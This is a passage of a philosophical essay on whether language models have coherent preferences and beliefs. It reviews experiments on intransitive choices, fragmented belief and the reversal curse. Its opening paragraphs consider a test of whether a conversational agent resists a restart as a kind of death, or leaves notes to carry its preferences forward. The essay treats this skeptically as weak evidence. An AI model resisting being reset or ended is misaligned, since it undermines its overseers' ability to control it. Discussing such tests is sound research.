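Goldstein also suggests testing whether an agent resists when a user is about to end a conversation and start a new one. An agent of the model would have little reason to object, because its successor will have the same preferences and goals. An agent of the context can't count on this, because its successor will run on the same network but without the exchanges that shaped the agent's preferences. It may therefore regard the restart as a kind of death. Resistance would then be evidence for agents of the context.

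However, what a chatbot says about restarting is poor evidence. Stories about machines that fight to stay switched on are common, and Shanahan and colleagues warn that a model with a suitable prompt will play the part of such a machine. The test also assumes that the agent wants something beyond the present conversation. If it wants only to give a good answer, it loses nothing from a restart once the user has received one.

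In a less dramatic version, the model could leave a short note for the next conversation, with room for only a few of the things that might be useful there. If an agent of the context had come to prefer the poem, it would have a reason to record that preference, but an agent of the model would not need to, because its successor would prefer the poem anyway.

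## Whether one model holds several coherent outlooks

Even if each conversation starts afresh, the network behind all of them might hold a fixed set of outlooks, with one active at a time. In Goldstein's example of the three tasks, the circular preferences come from four rankings, none of which is circular. If each answer comes from one of these rankings, the model's preferences are transitive every time it chooses. A circle appears only when someone combines choices from different rankings. The adviser who always picks the nearest meeting place is a human example.

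### Two tests for choices that vary

When a chooser's answers vary, researchers have to define transitivity by how often it picks each option. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) describes two prominent ways to do this.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that a chooser who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. Choices meet this condition exactly when a single utility function fits the chooser's more frequent choice in each pair.

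A mixture of orderings is a model of choice in which each answer comes from one of several transitive rankings, picked at random. The probability of choosing A over B is then the total weight of the rankings that put A above B. For any three options, a mixture has to satisfy this inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The inequality holds for a mixture of rankings because it holds for each ranking alone, where each probability is 1 if the ranking agrees and 0 if it doesn't. A ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In any other ranking, at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the sum is at most 1. The sum for the mixture is a weighted average of these sums, so it is also at most 1. With up to five options, choices that satisfy the inequality for every three options, in every order, always fit some mixture. With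 more than five, they must also meet further conditions.

Here are both tests for four choosers, where A is the poem, B is chess and C is the letter. The last chooser is hypothetical and shows that the tests can also disagree in the opposite direction.

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Sum | Mixture test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein's model, sampling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fails | 0.8 | Passes |
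| Goldstein's model, greedy selection | 1 | 1 | 0 | Fails | 2 | Fails |
| Reward-trained model (utilities 2, 1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | Passes | 0.58 | Passes |
| Invented chooser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Passes | 1.2 | Fails |

So a chooser who is transitive at every moment could produce Goldstein's numbers. But if all three steps of a circle are equally likely, the choices pass the mixture test only when each step's probability is at most two thirds, which is exactly the rate in the adviser example. A model that followed the circle 90 per cent of the time at each step could not be drawing its answers from transitive rankings in this way.

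Greedy selection also undermines the defence. It turns a 60 per cent majority into a certainty, and no ranking fits all three of the resulting answers. Each answer then reflects a majority of the rankings, as in the club of ten, instead of the answers following one ranking at a time.

Passing the mixture test isn't strong evidence of orderly preferences either. A chooser who tosses a coin every time passes easily, with 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. To show that a model has several outlooks, researchers need to identify the rankings and test whether they predict anything.

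### Looking for several rankings in real models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to do this with seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. All seven were small enough to run on one or two graphics processors. They gave each model four tasks, each with 50 items:

- which of two jokes is funnier
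- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice
- which of two American cities has more inhabitants
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, and the models compared every pair many times. The researchers used four wordings of each question, showed each pair in both orders, and labelled the options with random letters, so that a tendency to pick "A" or the first option would not look like a preference for a particular joke.

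They first tested whether a single ranking with some noise could explain the answers. In such a ranking, each item has a fixed score. For every comparison, the chooser adds an independent random error to each score and picks the item with the higher total. If it picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time, because the scores of A and C are further apart than those of either other pair. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity.

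Chawla and colleagues measured how far the answers departed from a single consistent ranking and compared the result with 1,000 simulated sets of answers from a single noisy ranking. In nearly every case, the departure was too large for noise to explain. It was still too large when they analysed each combination of wording and order separately. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

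Models can produce this result even if their most frequent choices are transitive. A model that picks A over B and B over C 70 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent of the time, violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though its most frequent choices consistently rank A first, B second and C third.

Chawla and colleagues say that they reject every "random utility model", but they use the term only for models that give each item a fixed score plus independent errors. The older literature also includes models in which the utilities vary together in any way, and H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that random utility in this wider sense amounts to a mixture of rankings. The result therefore counts against a single ranking with independent noise, but not against the wider class of models.

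### How many rankings the models seemed to have

They then fitted a mixture model to the answers. It assumes that the language model has up to five sets of scores and picks one at random for each answer, with fixed weights. The language model then chooses between the two items with odds that depend on the difference in their scores, much as in the exponential formula for reward training. The mixture model also allows for some answers to be coin tosses, because language models often respond to hard moral cases by declining to judge and stating that the choice is random.

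They summarized the results as an effective number of rankings. One ranking with all the weight counts as 1, and two with equal weights count as 2. Goldstein's four rankings, with weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, would count as about 3.8. An asterisk marks estimates from fits that did not converge well.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
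| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The number of rankings varies by topic as well as by model. Gemma 4 31B has one ranking for moral dilemmas but about three for jokes. The highest figures are hard to interpret because the method allowed at most five rankings. A value of 4.89 means the weight was spread almost evenly over all five, so the true number could be higher. In tests on artificial data, the method was also less accurate at recovering five rankings than at recovering fewer.

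For the moral dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues also analysed human answers and found an effective number of 2.57. That figure comes from many people's pooled answers, and each person might have only one moral outlook, so we can't use it to judge whether DeepSeek-R1 is more divided than a single person.

The crowd's largest component, with 59 per cent of the weight, favoured sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, with 26 per cent, favoured sparing doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. Gemma 4's only ranking resembled the crowd's largest component. Gemma 3's two main rankings resembled neither, and one of them placed a pregnant woman among those to spare but a child in a pushchair among those to sacrifice. That ranking is transitive, and so formally coherent, but it's hard to see what defensible moral view it would express.

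The factual tasks show a different kind of division. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but the ranking DeepSeek-R1 weighted most heavily put it 41st of the 50 cities, and two of its other rankings put it third, almost level with New York. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion because the errors recur and involve particular cities.

### Whether the extra rankings earn their place

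A statistical model with five rankings can fit a set of answers better than a model with one simply because it has more numbers to adjust. To rule this out, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs of items into five groups and predicted the choices in each group using rankings estimated from the other four. In most cases the mixture of five rankings predicted at least as well as a single ranking. The improvement was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

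They explain the small improvement on jokes and cities by saying that the models have nearly one ranking in each of these domains. Their estimates don't fit this explanation well, since the effective number of rankings was 4.86 for OLMo 3 on cities and 3.12 for Gemma 4 on jokes. Some of the rankings the method finds may therefore have little predictive value.

The mixture also leaves some of the inconsistency unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the method found just one ranking, yet the answers in all eight were less transitive than a single noisy ranking should produce. One of the eight, OLMo 3 on half-lives, had the largest excess of intransitivity reported for that task.

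Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings come from training on text by millions of people with incompatible values, and on feedback from raters who also disagree. They describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". But they claim only that models behave *as if* their choices came from several preference orderings, and they say that nobody has independently confirmed that the rankings exist. They also acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look much like several rankings. Suppose a model has one sense of humour but sometimes misreads puns. Its errors on jokes with puns would be correlated, and the statistical model might treat them as a second sense of humour.

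### Inconsistent beliefs in separate compartments

Philosophers give a similar account of people who contradict themselves. In *Logic for Equivocators*, David Lewis (1982) used his own beliefs about Princeton as an example. He had thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, none of which contained all three. One fragment contained the belief that the street ran east to west. Another contained the beliefs that the railway ran north to south and that the street was parallel to it, so according to that fragment the street also ran north to south.

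Each fragment was consistent and guided him in its own circumstances. Suppose the first guided him on Nassau Street and the second at the station. On the street, he would have pointed along it if someone had asked where the sun would set. At the station, he would have said that a person on Nassau Street should look across it to see the sunset. He might not have noticed the conflict as long as he never had to give both answers at once. It would be absurd to conclude that he had no beliefs about Princeton.

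Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that to describe someone whose beliefs conflict, we have to say when she can use each piece of information, as well as what she believes. In one of their examples, a witness confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police line-ups, but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. Saying that she believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't wouldn't distinguish her from a witness with the opposite pattern, who picked beardless men and described a bearded one. To predict what each witness will do, we have to know which information she can use in which circumstances.

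Their paper gives a close human parallel to the "reversal curse" in language models. A man called Jack can say at once that Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but can't remember who lives in 23-H when asked. Whether he can access the information depends on what he needs it for.

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo develop a decision theory for people whose beliefs are fragmented. It represents one state of mind by several credence functions, each for a different kind of choice. This could describe the incoherent football forecasts. Suppose a fan uses one credence function when he thinks about a single team and another when he thinks about two. He might put Red at 30 per cent, Blue at 40 and "Red or Blue" at 30. A bookmaker could take his money, but each forecast comes from a coherent set of credences.

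*The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum 2021) defends the psychological version that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also accept, on which people actually store beliefs in separate fragments. On this view, the mind automatically starts to revise a belief and its negation only if both are in the same fragment. One piece of evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room to expect food when a bell rings, then learns in another room that the bell no longer means food. Back in the first room, it salivates at the bell again. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that the second room never activated the fragment the dog had formed in the first, so the new lesson left it unchanged.

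If these accounts are right, belief may require coherence only within each fragment. *Fragmentation and the preface paradox* similarly keeps the core of the consistency requirement but rejects the idea of a single unified state of belief. The second step of the three-step argument would then have to be weaker, and contradictions between conversations would no longer show that a model has no beliefs.

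### Whether enough fragments could fit anything

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that fragmentation accounts explain very little. They predict what a person will do only if we know which fragment is active, but calling a fragment active just means that it is guiding the person's behaviour. The claim that people act on a belief whenever its fragment is active therefore means only that they act on it whenever they act on it. If psychologists discovered what brings a belief to mind, such as a reminder or recent use, their findings would explain the behaviour without reference to fragments.

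The danger for language models is that if every question can activate a different ranking, some set of rankings will fit any answers, including those of a model that always follows the circle. Elga and Rayo accept that if the circumstances in their account are too specific, the account becomes a mere list of what someone does. They want circumstances specific enough to capture most of a person's behaviour but broad enough to reveal a pattern, though they don't give a precise rule for striking this balance. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) favours the approach but also counts how to construct such models among its open problems.

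A mixture of orderings has much less freedom because its weights must be the same for every question, so the mixture test can rule it out however many rankings it contains. Testing predictions on held-out choices is a further safeguard. Someone who assigned a separate fragment to every pair of jokes could fit all the answers so far, but would have no basis for predicting a choice between two jokes the model had not yet compared. When a few rankings predict new choices better than one does, as Chawla and colleagues found for many of the moral dilemmas, the rankings are more than a restatement of the answers.

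This answers Norby's charge of triviality as it applies to the mixture, but the mixture's predictions are still limited. It predicts how often a model will give each answer, not which answer the model will give next. In Goldstein's example, predictions from the single best ranking are right 53 per cent of the time, and knowing all four rankings and their weights raises that to at most 60 per cent.

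### Outlooks drawn at random

In Lewis's example, circumstances determine which fragment guides him, so anyone who knows whether he is on the street or at the station can predict what he will do. Chance alone determines the ranking in Chawla and colleagues' statistical model. A person who rolled a die before each decision to choose a moral outlook would be much stranger than Lewis. We might say that she had no settled moral preferences, even if each outlook was perfectly orderly.

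A language model's rankings may still depend on cues that the statistical model leaves out, such as the items being compared. A dilemma about a pregnant woman might bring out a concern for the vulnerable, while one about two professionals might bring out a concern for status. A mixture can't represent this because its weights are the same for every pair. Researchers could look for such cues by changing one circumstance at a time, for instance by telling the language model that it is advising a hospital, and checking whether the weights shift in the same way on dilemmas it hasn't seen.

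How long an outlook lasts also matters. The three choices made by the model in Goldstein's example would sometimes form a circle if it drew a new ranking for each choice, but never if it drew one ranking at the start of a conversation and kept to it. Consistency alone wouldn't show that the model had kept to a ranking, though, as the game of twenty questions illustrates. What a model writes before it chooses may be more informative. Chawla and colleagues suggest examining models' written reasoning and activations. If a model reasoned about protecting the vulnerable just before the choices that fit that ranking, and about something else before the others, the ranking would look less like a statistical convenience.

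### Whose preferences they would be

If researchers confirmed that a model has several stable preference rankings, they would still have to decide whether the preferences belong to the model, to a separate subject for each ranking, or to nobody.

We attribute all of Lewis's fragments to Lewis partly because they overlap so much and serve the same person's aims. He could also use one to correct another. Once he noticed the conflict about Princeton, he could settle it and remember the result. A language model's rankings share a network and may overlap a good deal, but the model can settle a conflict between two of them only for the rest of a conversation. If its preferences belong to the whole model, it is a more divided subject than Lewis was.

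Treating each ranking as a separate agent avoids attributing conflicting desires to any one agent. In the club of ten members who vote on the three tasks, the members have preferences, though the club may have none. But each member also has beliefs, makes plans and could act alone, and a ranking of 50 jokes does none of this. An outlook would count as an agent only if it guided choices on many subjects, together with beliefs about how to get what it ranks highest. Chawla and colleagues fitted each task separately, so their results don't show whether the moral ranking that favors sparing children goes with a particular taste in jokes.

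A model's answers may fit several preference rankings without the model having any preferences. The human data make this possibility hard to dismiss, since the same method found several rankings in the answers of a crowd, and a crowd is not a subject with divided desires. A text predictor that reproduced the crowd's answers in the right proportions would give the same result. Its rankings would be real patterns in its output and would predict new answers, but the preferences behind them could all belong to the people whose text it learned from.

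Norby argues that if acting on a claim in some circumstances were enough for believing it, claims that people merely accept would count as beliefs too. A model might likewise accept an outlook for only one answer, without believing it. To tell the difference, researchers would have to test whether the outlook still affects the model's answers when the task changes, for example when a model that spares children in the car dilemmas has to divide a rescue budget.

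## How often models' choices are intransitive

The three-step argument requires incoherence to be pervasive, since people sometimes make circular choices too. Goldstein illustrates circular preferences with made-up token probabilities, so experiments are needed to find out how often real models make circular choices. In the experiments so far, such choices are uncommon, though few models' choices fit a single ranking perfectly.

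Published rates of transitivity failure range from about 2 per cent to about 87 per cent. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as a failure. For comparison, if a coin toss decided each choice between two options, 25 per cent of all sets of three options would be intransitive.

### Choices between gambles

Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on the gambles Tversky had used with his students, along with two newer sets. Each set contained five gambles. The prompt told the model to pick the gamble it would prefer and to answer with a single token. They ran every trial separately, so no choice could influence another. They used six ways of writing each gamble and ten random seeds, and collected 60,000 choices.

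They then ran 600 tests of whether the choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity or fit a mixture of orderings. A test counted as a failure if the choices were at least three times as probable under a statistical model that allows circular preferences as under the transitive one. Only 11 tests failed, and ten of those were tests of the mixture. Seven failures came from one small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and all 11 came from versions tuned for chat or for following instructions. Six occurred when the prompt gave the prize with a dollar sign and the chance of winning as a percentage, although the gambles were the same in every format.

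The design is close enough to the human experiments for a rough comparison. Regenwetter and colleagues also used sets of five gambles and 20 choices per pair, and about 4 per cent of their sets of human choices (2 of 54) departed significantly from a mixture of orderings, compared with about 3 per cent (10 of 300) for the Llama models. The statistical criteria differed, but there is no sign here that the models were less transitive than people.

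However, a model can pass these tests without having any preferences. Song and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the gamble listed first would appear to choose each gamble exactly half the time, as if at random. Such choices easily fit a mixture of orderings, and they leave the test of weak stochastic transitivity undecided. The untuned models consistently fitted the mixture best, as random choices also would.

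This may explain why only tuned models failed. A model needs fairly definite leanings to violate either condition, and the untuned models may not have had them. Song and colleagues suggest instead that tuning made the answers more variable. Either way, the result is early evidence, from old models, that circular choices are not pervasive, but it is not evidence that the models wanted one gamble more than another.

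### Dividing a budget

*Revealed Rationality* (Chen et al., 2023) reports a more favorable result from an even earlier experiment, in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods in problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others. The consistency of its purchases, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged above 0.997 in all four areas. People in comparable experiments scored lower.

The score measures how large a saving we must ignore to make a shopper's choices consistent. Suppose she spends 10 dollars on one basket when another would have cost 9. This suggests that she prefers the first, since she could have had the second and kept a dollar. The next week, prices have changed, and she spends 10 dollars on the second basket when the first would have cost 9. Her purchases now conflict. The conflict disappears if we ignore savings of 10 per cent or less, so her score is 0.9. A score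 of 0.997 means that ignoring savings of up to 0.3 per cent is enough.

Tests with two goods are easy to pass. A model that always spent half its money on each good would get a perfect score, whatever the prices, because its purchases would fit a simple utility function. Two-good tests are also poorly suited to finding the circles Goldstein describes. The economist Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that, with only two goods, purchases can form a longer circle only if two of them contradict each other directly. With three or more goods, three purchases can form a circle even when every pair is consistent. GPT-3.5's score therefore shows that its choices were consistent on a test where inconsistency is unlikely, and it barely tests Goldstein's prediction.

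### One utility function for many outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between outcomes of many kinds, described in 510 statements, and fitted a utility function to the choices. They reported that the function represented the choices well, and that preferences were transitive and remained stable when the questions were repeated. They also reported that larger and more capable models were more coherent. If this is right, Goldstein's first premise becomes less plausible as models improve.

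In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. They think the real test is whether a model's values carry over to new cases. If a model prefers a patient recovering most of her sight to a library getting a new wing, it should also prefer her full recovery to the new wing. If it prefers full recovery to partial recovery, partial recovery to the wing, and the wing to full recovery, its preferences form a cycle.

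To test this, they turned outcomes from the earlier study into "ladders" of seven versions, each better than the last in one respect. A language model wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and then another model checked that each step was an improvement. They kept 100 of the 146 ladders. The model being tested then had to choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 separate times per pair, half in each order. A ladder passed against a statement only if the model chose each better version at least as often as every worse one.

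| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

These figures don't support the claim that coherence simply grows with scale, since the middle-sized model did best in both columns. They also aren't rates of circular choice, because a whole ladder fails if a model chooses one version 50 per cent of the time and the next, better version 48 per cent of the time. A ladder has six steps, so if the steps were independent, a model that got each one right 91 per cent of the time would pass only about 57 per cent of the time, close to the result for GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

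A model that always picked the first option would also pass the test, because it would choose every version exactly half the time and produce a flat line. Ajayi and colleagues added measures of trend because a strict pass-or-fail result can mislead.

Their results weaken the evidence that a single utility function guides these models, so *Revealed Rationality* treats the claim about scale as contested. The results give Goldstein some support, because the models' preferences respond unreliably to changes that ought to matter, but they do not show that most of those preferences are circular.

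### Choices between moral violations

In Wasson and colleagues' test of moral choices, the rate of intransitivity depends heavily on what is counted. Five models gave their own judgment of which of two violations was morally worse, such as a woman throwing her cat across a room or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" directly instead of collecting repeated answers.

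Only 8 of the 60 sets of choices followed one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, as described earlier. When Wasson and colleagues required only that the more probable answers be transitive, 36 sets passed:

| Model | Sets with transitive majorities | Circular triples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 420 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 4 of 420 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 9 of 420 |
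| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 10 of 420 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 14 of 420 |

The last column is the total of the circles that they list. Each set compares seven violations, which can form 35 triples, and a single circular triple makes the set fail. This is why 40 per cent of the sets failed even though only 39 of the 2,100 triples, or about 2 per cent, were circular. Greedy selection would produce these circles, but sampling could produce others wherever a model was less than certain.

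Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of orderings, which looks much worse than the results for the Llama models. This is partly because Song and colleagues had only 20 choices per pair, so their test could not detect small departures. Wasson and colleagues had exact probabilities, so even a small departure made a set fail. A model that chose A over B and B over C 99 per cent of the time, but A over C only 90 per cent, would be very consistent but would still fail this test, because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.90 is more than 1. Several sets passed the 0.9 test and failed this one. The low pass rate is therefore evidence against the idea that these models draw each answer from a fixed collection of rankings, but it isn't evidence of frequent circles.

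### The effect of option order

The models' rankings often depended on which violation came first, which is a more serious problem for attributing moral preferences to them. Wasson and colleagues presented every set in both orders, and reversing the order changed the ranking or the circles in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok chose the same position both times in 18 of the 21 pairs, regardless of which violation was there, so its two rankings were almost exact opposites.

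Both of those rankings were perfectly transitive, so a habit of picking one position can produce an orderly ranking that has nothing to do with the options. For example, if the experimenter took all the pairs from one list and showed the earlier item first, a model that always picked the first option would reproduce the list's order. Transitive choices therefore aren't enough to establish a preference, and counting circular choices can make a model look more coherent than it is.

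Order does not explain every circle. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both made circular choices among the same three violations in both orders, apparently in the same direction each time. The violations were a staff member talking over a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy an American product. Goldstein predicts circles of this kind, but GPT-5.2 produced no others in the experiment.

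Averaging over the two orders doesn't solve the problem. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the test of transitive majorities and the mixture test. Gemini's averaged probabilities passed the mixture test although none of its individual sets did. Llama 4's averaged choices, however, contained 11 circles among 35 triples, more than expected from coin tosses, while its 12 separate sets contained only 14 circles altogether. Most likely, averaging cancelled its bias towards one position and left probabilities so close to one half that small differences decided the result.

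Wasson and colleagues cite recent findings that human moral judgements about the same seven principles are transitive. But those findings come from averaging over different examples of each principle, and most of the models' choices are also transitive when averaged in a similar way. We can't tell from this whether individual people would do better than individual models on a single set of examples.

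### Judging what someone else prefers

Some studies measure how consistently a model judges other people's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a short description of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. They then asked the models, in separate conversations, how much the person would pay.

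The test compares a model's separate estimates of what two options are worth with its direct comparison of them. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most 400 dollars for flight A and 450 dollars for flight B, and both tickets cost 350 dollars. When it compares the two offers directly, it should estimate that the traveller would be indifferent if B cost 50 dollars more. If it estimates that B would have to be cheaper for the traveller to be indifferent, its direct comparison favours A even though its separate estimates favour B.

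The dollar amounts rarely agreed exactly. For five of the six models, the two methods gave reliably different values in most comparisons. The best-fitting set of values differed from the models' average answers by about 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, but by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Clear reversals of the preferred option were much less common, from 1 of 48 comparisons for GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 to 6 of 48 for Claude Opus 4.8.

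People make similar reversals. In a 1971 experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the large one. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so we don't know whether people would have judged these travellers more consistently.

Developers also use language models to evaluate other models, by having them judge which of two answers to a question people would prefer. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) report that circles made up 4.7 per cent of GPT-4o's testable judgements, 12.2 per cent of Llama 4's and 15.3 per cent of Gemini 2.5's. They prompted each model three times per pair and took the majority choice.

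These rates are not directly comparable with the lower figure of 2 per cent for moral choices, because the denominators differ. Jahan and colleagues treated a triple as untestable if the judge had already preferred answer B to both A and C, because the last comparison could no longer complete a circle. If they counted only triples in which B beat one answer and lost to the other, a judge choosing at random would produce circles in half of the counted triples, compared with a quarter of all triples. A judge with a perfectly transitive ranking would put B in the middle only a third of the time, so two thirds of its triples would be excluded. On this reading, the published rates correspond to circles in about 2 to 6 per cent of all triples.

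Both studies bear mainly on whether models have coherent beliefs about people, and provide little evidence about the models' own desires. If a travel agent gave inconsistent estimates of what a client would pay, we might doubt that she had a settled opinion about the client, but she might still know exactly what she wanted for herself. Someone judging which of two answers is more popular might even be right to give circular verdicts, since a group's preferences can be circular even when each member's are transitive.

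### Close comparisons and forced answers

How often circles appear also depends on how close the options are in value. If one of three options clearly beats the other two, no circle can form, however arbitrarily the model chooses between those two. Ford and colleagues note that people also violate transitivity mostly among options of nearly equal value. A researcher can therefore get a low rate by comparing very different outcomes and a higher rate by comparing similar ones, even if the model's preferences are equally stable in both tests.

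Suppose that a model is indifferent among all three options in one of every 12 triples, and clearly prefers one option to the other two in the rest. If it has to choose, and does so at random when indifferent, its choices will be circular in about 2 per cent of triples, which is the rate Wasson and colleagues found. A model with orderly preferences might therefore produce their result if it had to choose even when it had no preference, though the result doesn't show that indifference was the cause.

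To separate indifference from incoherence, researchers could let the model say that it has no preference, or charge it a small fee for each swap, which an indifferent agent would refuse to pay. If the circular choices disappeared, they would not threaten the claim that the model has desires. If the model still paid for every swap, Goldstein would have the kind of evidence he needs.

Chawla and colleagues found inconsistency that random errors around a single ranking did not account for, which suggests that indifference cannot explain all of it. But choices can depart from a single noisy ranking in many ways without forming circles, so this result is compatible with a low rate of circles.

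### Reasoning before choosing

Song et al. and Wasson et al. measured choices that the models made without reasoning, because some of the untuned Llama models rambled when allowed to write freely and because token probabilities are easy to interpret only if the answer comes first. But many models now reason before they answer, and this seems to make their choices more coherent.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether models satisfy the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent that satisfies all four chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Continuity requires, roughly, that any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability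 is small enough. Independence requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when the same third gamble is mixed into both. The researchers found that models across different families and sizes satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned first.

Their overall score combines the four axioms, so it doesn't measure how often choices are circular. But a closer look at one small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, suggests how reasoning helps. Unless told otherwise, the model calculated a gamble's expected value, compared it with the sure payment, and nearly always took whichever was worth more, a method that can't produce circular choices.

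Reasoning might help less with choices that, unlike gambles, don't include the numbers needed for this calculation, such as a choice between writing a poem and playing chess. The ladders of Ajayi and colleagues partly test this, since their outcomes have no stated prices or odds. Reasoning helped all three versions of GPT-5.4 on these ladders, by 17 to 33 percentage points, and the smallest version with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But even in the best result, about a quarter of the ladders had at least one reversal.

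Models' choices became more orderly in these experiments when the models reasoned first. Lack of time to think is therefore probably not the reason that models which answer at once rarely make circular choices, and if anything, reasoning should make such choices rarer still. Goldstein could say that reasoning only moves the uncertainty to an earlier point, because the model still samples the considerations from which it reasons. That is possible, but it does not make the resulting choices circular.

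Reasoning doesn't remove every exploitable pattern. People usually ask more for something they own than they would have paid to get it, but Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models ask less. An agent that would pay 6 dollars for a mug but sell it for 4 would lose 2 dollars every time a trader sold it the mug and bought it back, even if its preferences among mugs, pens and books were transitive.

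### Changing the role or the mood

Most of these experiments keep the instructions the same and change only the options. Real conversations vary in many other ways, some of which affect what a model chooses. *Revealed Rationality* reports that Wen (2025) found models' budget choices became substantially less consistent when they were given specialist roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert. Tak and colleagues found that prompts describing even mild fear made models refuse every gamble, while prompts describing anger made Qwen3 gamble more, even when the sure payment was worth more.

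Such shifts could produce conflicts that the tests of transitivity miss. A model might rank three gambles consistently when told to be calm and in the opposite order when told to be afraid. If the user changed the mood between questions, the three choices could be intransitive even though the model passed the test in each mood. *Revealed Rationality* recommends testing consistency within one role at a time, on the grounds that it isn't clear that choices should agree across roles.

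These conflicts therefore support the premise of pervasive incoherence if the preferences belong to the network, because changing its role then exposes incoherence that the low rates of circular choices don't reveal. If the preferences instead belong to the character that the model is playing, the conflicts show only that a frightened investor and a bold one want different things. Wen's result is harder to explain this way, because the choices became less consistent within the assigned roles.

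## How far models' assertions and stated probabilities cohere

Experiments on choice are mainly evidence about desires. To test for beliefs, researchers ask a model logically related questions and compare its answers, which may be plain assertions or stated probabilities.

### Facts that models recall in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time when asked questions like "Who composed 'Abyssal Melodies'?", but when given the name and asked who the person was, it was right only 0.1 per cent of the time. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time, even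 though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success.

The problem affects only what a model has learned in training. If the sentence is in the context, the model can reverse it easily.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that reversing an ordinary sentence often changes its meaning. In the paper's example, "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness". There is therefore some reason for a text predictor to treat word order as important, but that reason doesn't apply to the composer case, where both questions concern the same fact.

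Newer models do much better. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts GPT-5 could supply when given the original passage, it recalled 82.9 per cent when the question followed the article's order and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. Reasoning cut this gap from 9 points to 2. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when they came with four answers to choose from.

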